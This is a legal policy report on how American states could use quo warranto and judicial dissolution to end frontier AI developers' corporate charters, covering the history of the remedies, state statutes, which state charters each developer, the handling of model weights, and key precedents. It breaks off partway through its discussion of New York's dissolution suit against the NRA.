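# Quo warranto and judicial dissolution as enforcement tools against frontier AI developers

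## Ending a corporation by law: what the terms mean and where they come from

An American state can use quo warranto and judicial dissolution to end a corporation it created. Quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority", is a court action in which the state makes a corporation justify its use of powers the state granted. Judicial dissolution is a court order that ends a corporation's legal existence. Shareholders sometimes seek such an order against their own company, but this report concerns cases that states bring. The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer and an elected official in most states, normally files the suit. Lawyers developed these actions for use against towns, banks and railroads. The actions also apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because most American developers are corporations too.

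### What a charter grants, and on what condition

A charter is the document, filed with a state, that creates a corporation and sets its purposes and powers. Section 101 of the Delaware Code allows anyone, wherever they live, to file for a charter to carry on any lawful business. Delaware's rules are especially important because so many large companies incorporate there, including 67.7% of the Fortune 500, according to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*.

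Filing gives the founders three advantages. The company has a separate legal existence, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It has perpetual life, so it continues when its founders die or sell their shares. And its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company fails they lose what they invested, but its creditors ordinarily cannot take their homes and savings. William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) taught law to a generation of Americans, explained perpetual life by comparing a corporation to the Thames, which stays the same river while its water changes. A corporation's past, present and future members are one person in law, "a person that never dies". Without a charter, twenty scholars who held land together would have to convey it again every time one of them left.

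Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose stated in the charter against shareholders' returns.

Because the state grants these advantages, it can attach a condition to them. In Blackstone's classic account, a corporation that neglects or abuses its powers "has broken the condition upon which it was incorporated", and the incorporation is void. Other lawyers prefer to speak of a contract. According to *Quo Warranto in Missouri*, a 1972 note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, the theory in that state is that a corporation makes an implied contract to obey the state's laws and keep to its purposes, and loses its charter for breach. On either account the state is the injured party, which limits who may sue. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in 1809 that only the commonwealth could seek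 to dissolve a corporation, because the commonwealth was free to overlook the breach. A competitor or an injured customer therefore could not sue for dissolution.

Delaware now grants corporate existence conditionally, since under section 106 of its code a new company exists from the date of filing "subject to dissolution". Free Speech For People, an advocacy group, goes further in its *Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act* and describes charters in virtually every state as conditional on good behavior. That description is fair as doctrine, but courts everywhere regard revocation as an extreme remedy and seldom order it.

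### How the two actions fit together

Quo warranto is a kind of lawsuit that may end in a corporation's dissolution or in a milder outcome. A state may also obtain dissolution without using quo warranto.

Delaware's main provision for revoking a corporation's charter, section 284 of the Delaware Code, does not use the term "quo warranto." Under that section, the attorney general files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, and the court may revoke the charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The term does appear in section 323, which deals with a corporation that disobeys a certain kind of court order for 30 days.

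Texas has kept both statutory dissolution and quo warranto. Under the statute, a court can end a corporation in the public interest if the company, or a senior manager acting in its affairs, has a felony conviction, the felonious conduct was persistent, and ending the company is necessary to prevent more of it. Quo warranto needs no conviction. In *Paxton v. Annunciation House, Inc.* (2025), which arose from the attorney general's attempt to revive quo warranto against a migrant shelter, the Supreme Court of Texas rejected the argument that the felony statute had replaced the older action.

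Winding up follows dissolution and means collecting the company's assets, paying its debts and distributing what is left. A court may appoint a receiver to take control of the company's property and carry this out. Section 278 of the Delaware Code continues the corporation's existence for three years after dissolution, or longer if the Court of Chancery orders it, so that it can finish its lawsuits, sell its property and pay what it owes. In Blackstone's day, by contrast, dissolution cancelled debts owed to and by the corporation, and its land went back to whoever had given it. The modern rule protects creditors and stops a company from using dissolution to escape claims by people it has harmed.

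### Four events that people confuse with dissolution

Lawyers sometimes call charter revocation the "corporate death penalty". Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a teaching text, gives as its example Delaware's 2018 action against Backpage.com, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. People also use the phrase for at least four other outcomes, none of which by itself ends the corporation.

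Losing a licence does not end a company, because a charter creates the company and a licence only permits it to do some particular thing. Under section 732 of Delaware's banking title, for example, a new bank can exist as a corporation but has no right to do any business until the State Bank Commissioner issues a further certificate. A bank that lost its permission to operate would be idle, but it would still exist as a company.

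Debarment excludes a company from government business, usually for a fixed term. A government agency can impose it without going to court, and the company may keep selling to everyone else. Debarment could badly hurt a developer with large defense contracts but might barely affect one that relies on consumer subscriptions.

A criminal charge can also destroy a business before sentencing, because clients, lenders and staff leave. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed this way in 2002, without a dissolution order. Fear of such a collapse is one reason prosecutors offer deferred prosecution agreements, which postpone prosecution while a company meets set conditions.

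Liquidation in bankruptcy depends on debt and does not require misconduct. Under federal law, a trustee sells the company's assets and pays its creditors, though the empty corporation may remain registered with the state afterwards. Delaware has its own procedure for insolvent companies in section 291, which allows a creditor or stockholder, but not the attorney general acting in that role, to ask for a receiver. Dissolution, by contrast, can apply to a solvent company, so a developer's ability to pay any fine is not a defense to a quo warranto suit.

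### From barons to trusts

Quo warranto began as a way for the English king to challenge privileges held by his nobles. In the thirteenth century, a "franchise" was a privilege to perform a royal function or take a profit that would otherwise go to the king. Edward I came to the throne after years of war between crown and barons, and sent out commissioners to find out who held franchises and on what basis. The Statute of Gloucester of 1278, translated in *Edward I: Statutes and Ordinances*, ordered sheriffs to proclaim that everyone claiming a franchise must appear on a set day and show "by what warrant" they held it. If someone stayed away, the sheriff was to seize the franchise until they came to answer. The burden of proof was on the holder, not the king.

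Many families had no document to show, and the barons resisted. Edward compromised in 1290. Under *The Statute of Quo Warranto*, a holder could keep a franchise by proving that the family had used it continuously since the time of Richard I, a century earlier, provided they had not misused it. Claims based on a royal charter would be judged by the charter's terms. The Supreme Court of Texas describes the statutes of 1278 and 1290 together as a retreat, but the wording of the 1278 statute better fits the start of the campaign. The king's lawyers still established the more important principle that a franchise could exist only by royal grant.

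Crown lawyers then kept the question but replaced the old writ (a formal royal command that opened a case) with an "information in the nature of quo warranto", which the attorney general could file directly in the Court of King's Bench without waiting for travelling judges. According to *Quo Warranto in Missouri*, the writ had been slow, and a judgment on it bound even the Crown. The information was at first a criminal accusation and later became purely civil. A statute of 1710 let private persons prompt the attorney general to file one, with the court's permission. Because the information replaced the writ, American statutes still refer to actions "in the nature of" quo warranto.

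By the seventeenth century the Crown was using the action against corporations, and the best-known targets were political. Charles II's government seized the charter of the City of London. Blackstone thought the proceedings were perhaps regular "in strictness of law" but wrote that they gave "great and just offence". Parliament later enacted that London could never again forfeit its charter for any cause. Modern defendants who accuse an attorney general of punishing an opponent are making an old complaint.

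The Massachusetts Bay Company, a corporation that governed a colony, was another target. In June 1683 Edward Randolph, the king's customs collector, accused it in written articles of exceeding its charter and making laws repugnant to those of England. A writ of quo warranto followed on June 27, but the company lost its charter through a different proceeding, scire facias, which calls on the holder of a royal grant to show why a court should not cancel it. Albert Matthews, in notes printed in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts's transactions for 1913–1914, dates the judgment to October 1684 and places it in the Court of Chancery. The royal commission of October 1685 to Joseph Dudley, who was to govern in the company's place, names scire facias as the writ. The Supreme Court of Texas credits the quo warranto writ with revoking the charter in 1683, which looks like a mistake.

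Boston had heard rumors of the judgment by January 1685, but the colonists carried on as before. They elected a governor under the voided charter on May 12, 1686, two days before Randolph landed with a copy of the judgment. The court's decision had changed very little in the colony for about nineteen months because nobody had arrived to carry it out.

After independence the American states took the king's place. The leading statement of how far their power went is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terrett v. Taylor* (1815). Virginia had passed laws claiming the property of its Episcopal churches, and local overseers of the poor claimed 516 acres that belonged to a church in Alexandria. Justice Joseph Story, writing for the Court, accepted that a private corporation may lose its franchises by misusing them or failing to use them, and called this "a tacit condition annexed to the creation of every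 such corporation". But the government needed a court's judgment to enforce the forfeiture. A legislature could not repeal a private charter and take the property for the state. No one had brought a quo warranto suit against the church, so Story's statement about forfeiture was an aside, though later courts have treated it as good law. Under his reasoning, a developer's charter is conditional, and only a judge may find that the developer has broken the condition.

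State governments used the power against banks. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in *President of the Bank of Vincennes v. State* (1823), Indiana's legislature was told in its 1821 session that the bank had violated its charter, and it had the governor appoint an agent to sue. Courts did not treat every default as a ground for forfeiture. In *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*, an Arkansas case, failure to pay interest on state bonds was not a ground because it only created a debt, but transferring all the bank's assets to trustees for its creditors was.

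Around 1890 attorneys general began using the action against the trusts, arrangements that put competing companies under common control. Nebraska's supreme court dissolved a distilling company for "abuse of the corporate franchise". In the sugar trust litigation, New York's highest court asked whether the corporation had exceeded or abused its powers, and whether that threatened or harmed the public. A Delaware court still quoted those two questions in 1954, in *Young v. National Ass'n for Advancement of White People*. The states won important judgments, but the sugar and oil combinations then reorganized under New Jersey charters.

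### Why the action declined

The Supreme Court of Texas, drawing on the legal historian Herbert Hovenkamp, gives two main reasons why states came to police corporations less. The first is that charters became less specific. Early charters each named a purpose, such as building a railroad or running a bank, so a court could easily tell whether a company had strayed from it or never pursued it. Courts lost that standard once companies could incorporate for general business purposes. "Nonuse" mostly disappeared as a ground for ending a corporation, though it remains in Delaware's statute, which exempts companies for their first two years. The second reason is that shareholders gained better tools for policing managers, and the state left more of that work to them.

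This explains a good deal but probably not everything, because shareholders sue over harm to their investment, and a company can hurt the public while making its shareholders rich. The growth of corporate criminal law and of specialist regulators must have mattered too. Blackstone believed that a corporation could not commit a crime, which left forfeiture as one of the few public punishments. An attorney general who can seek fines has less need for forfeiture, which also harms employees and customers.

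The power remains in force even when states stop using it. Texas wrote it into its constitution in 1876, though one delegate worried that it would burden the attorney general too much, and the state's statute has hardly changed since 1879. In the 1970s, Texas relied on the constitutional power to sue Southwestern Bell over allegedly extortionate telephone rates. The state obtained an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), and the company survived.

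### The stages of a modern case

A case against a frontier developer would run roughly in this order, though details differ from state to state.

1. **Choice of state.** The home state, which chartered the company, can end its existence. A host state, meaning any other state in which it does business, can at most shut it out of that state.
2. **Grounds.** The attorney general gathers records and testimony, and decides whether the misconduct is grave enough to count as an abuse of the charter.
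3. **Filing and defences.** In Delaware the suit opens with a complaint in the Court of Chancery. In Texas the attorney general must first ask a judge for leave to file. The company then contests the facts, the law and perhaps the motive.
4. **Remedy.** A judge who finds for the state need not dissolve the company. Missouri courts, for instance, may impose a fine or forbid only the abusive activity, and are reluctant to go further unless it would serve a public purpose.
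5. **Winding up.** Receivers or trustees take control, pay creditors and dispose of the assets. An AI developer's assets include its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and can be copied like any file, so the court has to settle who may hold them and what happens to existing copies.

The company can settle, reorganize or try to move to another state during the process, and the prospect of a suit may change its conduct before anyone files one.

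## Which state can dissolve which developer

Only the state that chartered a company can dissolve it, so a prosecutor's choice of which company to sue largely determines where to sue. A frontier developer is often a group of companies whose charters may come from different states. News reports tend to blur this. Quartz describes Elon Musk's AI business as a division of SpaceX, his rocket company, but a division has no charter for a court to revoke. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four advocacy groups filed in San Francisco in November 2026, had to be more exact. It names two separate companies, SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, as defendants, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and two OpenAI companies.

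### The developers and their home states

Stock market filings are the best public evidence of where a company is incorporated. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists Texas. OpenAI has also filed for an offering, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so its entries in the table date from its restructuring in October 2025. The entries for Alphabet, Google and Meta are based on annual reports from early 2025. Companies sometimes reincorporate in another state, so a prosecutor should check the state's business register again on the day of filing suit.

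| Company | Legal form | Home state | Main place of business | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit corporation | Delaware | San Francisco, California | October 2025 |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | San Francisco, California | October 2025 |
| Anthropic, PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | San Francisco, California | October 2026 |
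| Alphabet Inc. (Google's parent) | Corporation | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Early 2025 |
| Google LLC | Limited liability company | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Early 2025 |
| Meta Platforms, Inc. | Corporation | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Early 2025 |
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Corporation | Texas | Starbase, Texas | September 2026 |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Corporation; limited liability company | Probably Nevada | Palo Alto, California, before the merger with SpaceX | January 2026 |

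The last row covers the business that Musk founded in 2023 as xAI, a Nevada public benefit corporation. It dropped its public benefit status by May 2024, according to Quartz, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., a Nevada corporation, through two Nevada subsidiaries, one of them a limited liability company. The business became SpaceXAI and then, in October 2026, SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk changed the name after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". The name changes would not have moved the companies out of Nevada, so Nevada is the likely home state of both.

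Delaware is therefore the home state of six of these nine companies, and all six have their headquarters in California. Most of the witnesses and a large share of the customers are also in California, but California cannot dissolve any of the six. Delaware's attorney general can seek their dissolution, but answers to the voters of a state with about a million people, whose government gets a large part of its revenue from taxes and fees on companies. That revenue gives Delaware a financial reason to be cautious, though the state could also lose business if it became known for sheltering lawbreakers.

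### Why a host state can only shut a company out

A corporation's home state grants its legal existence, so only that state can revoke it. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) that a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation". It may do business in another state with that state's consent, which companies now get by registering there as a "foreign" (out-of-state) corporation. SpaceX has done this in California. It was formed in Texas and has an office in Hawthorne, according to a California Secretary of State record.

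A host state can withdraw a corporation's permission to do business there. New York has one of the clearer rules. Under section 1303 of its Business Corporation Law, the attorney general may ask a court to annul a foreign corporation's authority to do business if the corporation has done something in New York that would be grounds for dissolving a New York corporation. Under section 1312, a company that does business there without authority cannot sue in the state's courts, for example over unpaid bills, but its contracts stay valid and it can still defend itself. A company that lost its authority would keep its charter, money and models, and its customers in the other 49 states.

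Excluding a company from a state may achieve little if the company can reorganize. In 1900, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas judgment that cancelled the permit of the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Missouri corporation, to do business in the state because it had broken Texas antitrust law. Its owners dissolved it in Missouri, formed a new Missouri company with the same name and had a new Texas permit within about three months. Texas later discovered that Standard Oil still held most of the shares. It sued again and won both an expulsion and a fine of more than $1.6 million, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1909.

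The Constitution also limits what a host state can do. In *International Textbook Co. v. Pigg* (1910), a Pennsylvania correspondence school sued a student in Kansas for unpaid fees, and the student objected that the school had not met the state's conditions for foreign corporations. The Supreme Court sided with the school because Kansas could not impose such conditions on interstate business. A developer that sells subscriptions over the internet from servers in another state would make the same argument. Exclusion is most likely to survive a legal challenge when a state applies it to offices, staff and data centers within its borders. Such an exclusion would matter most in California, where the attorney general would have to weigh it against the loss of jobs and tax revenue.

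Host states have other tools. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco case want an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to any company that breaks the law in California, regardless of which state it comes from. A court can order a Delaware company to stop an unlawful practice without deciding whether to dissolve the company.

### What the home-state statutes allow

In Delaware, the attorney general decides whether to sue. Under section 284, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, the Court of Chancery can revoke a charter only "upon motion by the Attorney General". The attorney general "shall proceed" by complaint in that court, but this wording only sets the method of filing and creates no duty to file. The code does not define abuse, misuse or nonuse, the grounds for revocation, so their meaning depends on what judges have treated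 as serious enough.

Section 284 covers corporations, including nonprofits such as the OpenAI Foundation, but not limited liability companies such as Google LLC. Section 18-112 of Delaware's LLC Act gives the state a parallel power over those companies, as Open Casebook notes, so a developer cannot escape a suit by choosing the LLC form. Delaware relied on section 18-112 in the Backpage case.

Section 323 covers a narrow situation, where a corporation keeps disobeying a writ of mandamus, a court order to perform a legal duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), anyone with an interest in that case may report the disobedience to the attorney general, who must then act. A developer would have to defy a court openly before this applied, which seems unlikely for a company with competent lawyers.

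California has two statutes that differ in reach. Section 1801 of the Corporations Code lets the attorney general sue to dissolve a "domestic" corporation, meaning one chartered in California. The grounds include seriously violating the statutes that regulate corporations, fraudulently abusing corporate powers, and failing to pay state corporate tax for five years. If the company could correct the problem itself, for example by amending its charter, the attorney general must first give it 30 days' written notice. None of the developers in the table is chartered in California, so for now the section applies only to any California subsidiaries they may have.

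Section 803 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the state's version of quo warranto, applies to any corporation that unlawfully holds or exercises a "franchise" within the state, so it can reach a Delaware company. A judgment excludes the company from the franchise and may add a fine of up to $5,000, which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. A prosecutor would have more trouble identifying the franchise, because a software company, unlike a cable or water company, needs no special grant from a public body to sell subscriptions. A court might accept that the right to do business in California as a corporation is itself a franchise, but a prosecutor could not rely on that outcome.

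Under section 1101 of New York's Business Corporation Law, the attorney general may sue to dissolve a corporation that obtained its charter by fraud, exceeded its legal authority, did business "in a persistently fraudulent or illegal manner", or abused its powers contrary to the state's public policy. The company has a right to a jury, which it would not have in Delaware's Court of Chancery. None of the main developers has a New York charter, so these grounds matter mostly because section 1303 also makes them grounds for excluding out-of-state companies from New York.

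Most of these provisions use "may". Minnesota's is different. Section 556.07, in Minnesota Statutes' *Corporate Charter, Vacation* (2023), begins by allowing the attorney general to sue on five grounds:

- breach of the law that created the corporation or altered its charter;
- an abuse of powers for which the law imposes forfeiture;
- failure to use its powers;
- conduct that amounts to giving up its corporate rights;
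- use of a privilege that the law never gave it.

It then provides that the attorney general "shall bring action in every case of public interest" where there is reason to believe that the state can prove one of them. Under California's section 803, the attorney general similarly "must" sue when there is reason to believe that a corporation is unlawfully exercising a franchise, or when the governor directs the attorney general to sue.

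These duties are weaker than their wording suggests. An attorney general can nearly always answer that the evidence is too thin, or in Minnesota that the case is not one of public interest, and judges are reluctant to order a prosecutor to bring a case the prosecutor expects to lose. The wording is more useful as political pressure, because an official who declines has to give a reason that fits the statute. No developer in the table has a Minnesota charter, but a future developer that incorporated there would face the strictest wording of the four states.

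### When private citizens can start or join a case

A relator is a private person who prompts an attorney general to sue. In the 2016 Delaware Code, section 284 had the attorney general proceed either on the office's own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party", but the legislature has since removed those words. Anyone may still write to the attorney general with evidence, but the letter has no legal effect.

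California keeps the older system. Both of its statutes allow the attorney general to sue on a private party's complaint. In quo warranto cases, a private person can conduct the suit with the attorney general's permission. In deciding whether to grant it, the office considers whether the suit raises a substantial question for a court and whether it would serve the public interest. The office can also take over the case later. In 1998 a coalition of activist groups petitioned Attorney General Dan Lungren under both statutes to revoke the charter of the Union Oil Company of California, the California subsidiary of a Delaware parent. The petition was more than a hundred pages long, and Lungren's office rejected it within days.

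In Minnesota, the attorney general must sue in cases that are not of public interest if a private party gives "satisfactory security" to cover the state's costs. The attorney general still brings the case in the state's name. A rival company or a wealthy campaigner could afford the security more easily than an injured user.

Free Speech For People (2015) proposes a model act that would end the attorney general's monopoly on revocation suits. Citizens and shareholders could sue if they allege three different corporate felonies within ten years. This would allow a suit even when the attorney general is too cautious or too friendly with the company to bring one. It would also let competitors and political opponents threaten a company's existence. The felony threshold is the only real protection against that, and plaintiffs need only allege the felonies to file.

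Until a state passes such a law, private groups have to ask for something less than dissolution, as the San Francisco plaintiffs do. Private groups have a better chance of taking part once a court has dissolved the company. Under section 279 of the Delaware Code, any creditor, stockholder or director of a dissolved corporation can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver, and so can "any other person who shows good cause". A safety organization worried about the fate of the model weights could try to persuade the court that its concern is good cause.

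### Parents, subsidiaries and who holds the models

Each company in a corporate group is a separate legal entity, so dissolving one does not dissolve the others. Before choosing a defendant, the attorney general needs to know which company owns the weights, which one owns or rents the computers, and which one employs the researchers. Licences and contracts within the group usually determine this, but they are rarely public, so the attorney general would probably have to demand them before filing.

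If a state dissolves a subsidiary that sells access to a model but the parent holds the weights, the parent can charter a new subsidiary in a day and license the same model to it. The suit would have a lasting effect only if the dissolved subsidiary held something hard to replace, such as a major government contract or a data center lease.

A subsidiary that holds the weights looks like a better target, but dissolving it could deliver the weights to the parent company that directed the misconduct. Under section 281 of the Delaware Code, whatever is left after creditors are paid goes to the stockholders, and a wholly owned subsidiary's only stockholder is its parent. Section 284 offers a way around this, because it lets the Court of Chancery make whatever orders about the assets are "just and equitable". The attorney general would have to ask for such an order, and the parent would reply that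 the section also requires the court to be fair to stockholders.

Dissolving the parent can also give a receiver control of the subsidiary, because the parent's property includes its shares in the subsidiary. The receiver can vote those shares, replace the subsidiary's directors and decide what happens to the models. But the subsidiary survives. Unless the court orders otherwise, the receiver will sell the shares or distribute them to the parent's stockholders, and the models will stay in use under new owners.

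The attorney general must also prove a case against the parent itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable for what the subsidiary did. The government had to show either that the parent had taken part directly or that there was reason to ignore the separation between the companies, such as fraud. A court would probably require similar proof before dissolving a parent. It is also hard to imagine a judge dissolving Alphabet, which owns Google's search engine, YouTube and a self-driving car company, over the conduct of one AI laboratory.

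OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is a charity. After the 2025 restructuring it held about 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group, the commercial company, and it can appoint the Group's directors. If Delaware dissolved only the Foundation, OpenAI Group would keep operating without the body meant to hold it to its mission. A prosecutor worried about dangerous models would more sensibly sue OpenAI Group and leave the Foundation in place. Both are Delaware corporations, so the same court could deal with them together if necessary.

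Control of Anthropic also lies partly outside the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. After the share offering, a separate LLC belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Dissolving that LLC would change who controls Anthropic but leave the company in existence. If Anthropic itself were dissolved, the founders could still start another company unless a court ordered otherwise.

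A Texas court could dissolve SpaceX, the parent company, under the state's quo warranto or felony provisions, but it could not dissolve a Nevada subsidiary, and Nevada could not dissolve the parent. Dissolving both companies would require the two states' attorneys general to cooperate, and either could settle separately.

Corporate groups can also move assets between their companies. A Delaware corporation normally needs a stockholder vote to sell substantially all its assets, but Section 271 exempts transfers to a wholly owned subsidiary of any entity type. Unless the charter requires a vote, a developer's board could therefore move the weights into a subsidiary before most stockholders knew about it. An attorney general who suspects this should sue the parent and the relevant subsidiaries together and ask at the start for an injunction against moving the weights.

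### Comparable powers abroad

Britain uses its power far more often than American states use theirs. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, a government minister who has received the results of an official investigation can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, which the court may do if it finds this "just and equitable". The minister does not need a conviction. The Insolvency Service, which handles these cases, typically wins dozens of orders a year, mostly against small companies that ran scams. British courts can also wind up a foreign company that has a strong enough connection to the country, although this does not end its existence at home. Germany's power is much narrower. Under section 396 of its Stock Corporation Act, a court may dissolve a company whose managers endanger the public good by breaking the law, but only if the supervisory board and the shareholders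 have failed to remove them. The highest authority of the federal state where the company has its seat must apply, and such cases are almost unknown. France treats dissolution as a criminal sentence. Article 131-39 of its Penal Code allows it if the founders created the company to commit the offence, or if the company departed from its purpose to commit an offence that carries at least three years in prison for an individual. The law on that offence must also list dissolution as a penalty. French prosecutors asked for dissolution in a 2009 fraud case against the Church of Scientology, but parliament had removed it as a penalty for fraud shortly before the trial began.

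## Proving misconduct grave enough for dissolution

The home-state statutes allow dissolution for "abuse" of corporate powers or for "persistently" illegal business, but they leave judges to decide how bad the conduct has to be. New York and Delaware have the most useful court decisions. In both states an attorney general should expect to prove four things:

1. The corporation broke the law or went beyond the powers in its charter.
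2. Its conduct harmed or threatened the public, and not only its own investors, members or donors.
3. The misconduct was serious and went on over time.
4. Milder remedies have failed, or would fail.

Neither state's statute requires the attorney general to show that milder remedies have failed. Judges still ask whether they have, because they can refuse dissolution even when the attorney general proves everything the statute requires.

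### The North River test

In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), Judge Finch set the standard that New York courts still apply. In April 1887 the refinery's stockholders voted unanimously to join a combination of sugar companies, the "sugar trust". In November they passed a resolution that claimed to withdraw. Three weeks later, however, they agreed to sell all their stock for $325,000 to a man who handed it to the trust's eleven-member board. The board then chose the refinery's directors and took its earnings, and the refinery stopped refining sugar.

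Finch held that the state must show misconduct that is "material and serious", not "merely formal or incidental". The misconduct must also have injured the public or tend to injure it. He put the burden of proof on the state, whereas under Edward I the holder of a franchise had to justify it.

The refinery argued that its stockholders had joined the trust and that the corporation itself had done nothing. Finch answered that a corporation can misbehave without a formal vote, and even by failing to act. The directors could have refused to record the transfer of shares to the trust, but they cooperated. An AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its board never approved the misconduct.

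Finch also found an injury to the public without finding that the trust had raised the price of sugar, and he declined to discuss monopoly. He considered it enough that the refinery had surrendered its independence to a board outside the state's supervision and had helped build a combination that could dominate an industry.

New York courts have refused to dissolve companies over smaller failings. In *People v. Oliver Schools* (1994), Judge Wesley listed several of these cases. One railroad had not run its trains for five days, another had not laid all the track in its franchise, and a shipping company had sometimes used routes its charter did not mention.

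### Delaware's cases

Delaware's judges have borrowed the New York test and made it more concrete. The main case is *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, which the attorney general brought in 1954 under what is now section 284. The defendant, a nonprofit corporation, opposed the admission of eleven Black students to Milford High School. The attorney general asked for an order stopping all its activities until the court could decide whether to revoke its charter.

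Vice Chancellor Marvel found that the group had urged a boycott of the school and joined an effort to break the compulsory attendance law. He also thought it had exceeded the powers in its charter. He still refused the order because the boycott no longer threatened attendance, he saw no clear fraud in the group's handling of members' money, and a total ban before trial would have amounted to a "death sentence". He also refused to dismiss the case, so the attorney general could still seek revocation at a full hearing.

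Marvel explained that judges are reluctant to decide for themselves which activities injure the general welfare. They look instead for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". One of his examples was an Indiana hotel company that lost its charter for running a gambling house. A Delaware attorney general therefore needs to identify particular laws that a company broke, and a general argument that it is dangerous is unlikely to be enough.

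In *Southerland v. Decimo Club, Inc.* (1928), the Delaware Court of Chancery forfeited the charter of a club incorporated as a nonprofit social club. Every member had to join a linked trust and pay it $5 a month, of which $2 supported the club and $3 bought shares in a business called Decimo Industries. The club would receive the trust's assets when the trust ended. The Chancellor judged the arrangement by how it worked rather than by the nonprofit label, and concluded that the club in substance owned the investments. According to Marvel's later account, the club lost its charter because it had used the nonprofit form to get around Delaware's corporation and tax laws.

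These precedents are a weak basis for a suit against a large business. Seitz (1958), in *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club*, dealt with another club that the attorney general accused of misusing its charter. A judge asked to dissolve a company with thousands of employees and millions of customers would probably rely heavily on New York's decisions.

### Companies that kept going after a warning

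New York's modern dissolutions mostly involve consumer fraud. In *People v. Abbott Maintenance Corp* (1960), a company advertised floor-waxing jobs when its real business was selling overpriced machines to applicants. The appeals court allowed the dissolution claim to go forward and held that the outcome would depend on the "magnitude and public importance" of the practices.

*Oliver Schools* illustrates how milder remedies can figure in a dissolution case. The company ran four business schools, whose students mostly paid with government-backed loans. When a student withdrew, the company had 30 days to refund part of the loan to the lender. Its overdue refunds grew from about $414,000 in January 1987 to about $739,000 in February 1989, while it promised the state's loan agency that it would stop paying them late. The attorney general sued only after the agency had suspended the company from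 the loan program and the schools had closed.

Wesley upheld the dissolution, which he said required a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse, involving a public rather than a private right". The company argued that the authorities commonly tolerated late refunds, but he found nothing in the record to support this. He added that the company's reasoning would bar dissolution whenever the state had first tried a milder measure. A history of broken promises to a regulator therefore helps the attorney general. The decision is a weaker precedent than it first appears, though, because the schools had already closed and the order put nobody out of work.

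Northern Leasing Systems was still operating when New York sued to dissolve it in 2016. It financed credit card terminals for small businesses through independent sales firms, whose representatives misled shop owners about the leases and, according to many customers, forged signatures. The state had already sued the company over unauthorized withdrawals from the bank accounts of nearly 110,000 former customers. That case ended in 2013 with a consent order forbidding further deception. In the dissolution case, the state filed sworn statements from 873 people.

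The company replied that the complaints came from a tiny share of its customers. The trial judge rejected this argument in a 2020 ruling published by New York Courts. Under an earlier precedent, violations in 0.44% of transactions had been enough to prove repeated fraud. The judge held the company liable for its own conduct rather than treating the salespeople as its agents. It had accepted and enforced the leases, created the market for the salespeople's deception and then ignored the complaints. Once she had found persistent fraud under a consumer protection statute, she treated the ground for dissolution as proved too. Justice Webber (2021), in *Matter of People v Northern Leasing Sys., Inc*, upheld the result on appeal, although it had been reached without a trial. But the order did not end the scheme. In New York Courts' *Matter of People v Leasing Expenses Co. LLC*, an appeals court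 later agreed that the defendants had carried on the same fraud.

### New York's suit against the National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA) has been a New York nonprofit corporation since 1871, although its headquarters are in Virginia. On August 6, 2020, New York Attorney General Letitia James sued to dissolve it. She also asked the court to remove Wayne LaPierre, its top executive, and to order him and three other current or former officers to repay money to the organization.

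Justice Joel Cohen's 2022 ruling in *People v. National Rifle Association of America*, published on FindLaw, recounts the allegations at length. Between 2015 and 2019 the NRA allegedly spent more than $1 million on private flights that did not carry LaPierre, some for his relatives. It reimbursed him for more than $1.2 million in expenses over five years. James also accused the NRA's leaders of retaliating against whistleblowers and the NRA of filing false annual reports with her office.

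James relied on two grounds in New York's nonprofit law. One covers business done in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner", wording that also applies to ordinary companies. The other applies when the people in control have "looted or wasted the corporate assets". According to New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022), the NRA argued that it was the victim of any wrongdoing and that the law did not justify punishing it or its members. James answered that she did not have to prove the whole organization was a sham. The NRA had also tried to leave New York by filing for bankruptcy in Texas, but a federal judge dismissed the case in May 2021 for lack of good faith.

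Cohen dismissed both dissolution claims on March 2, 2022. A judge who rules at that stage must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so James lost on dissolution even on her own version of events. Cohen gave several reasons:

- **Private harm.** When the attorney general sues, the statute makes the public interest "of paramount importance". James had described harm mainly to the NRA, its members and its donors.
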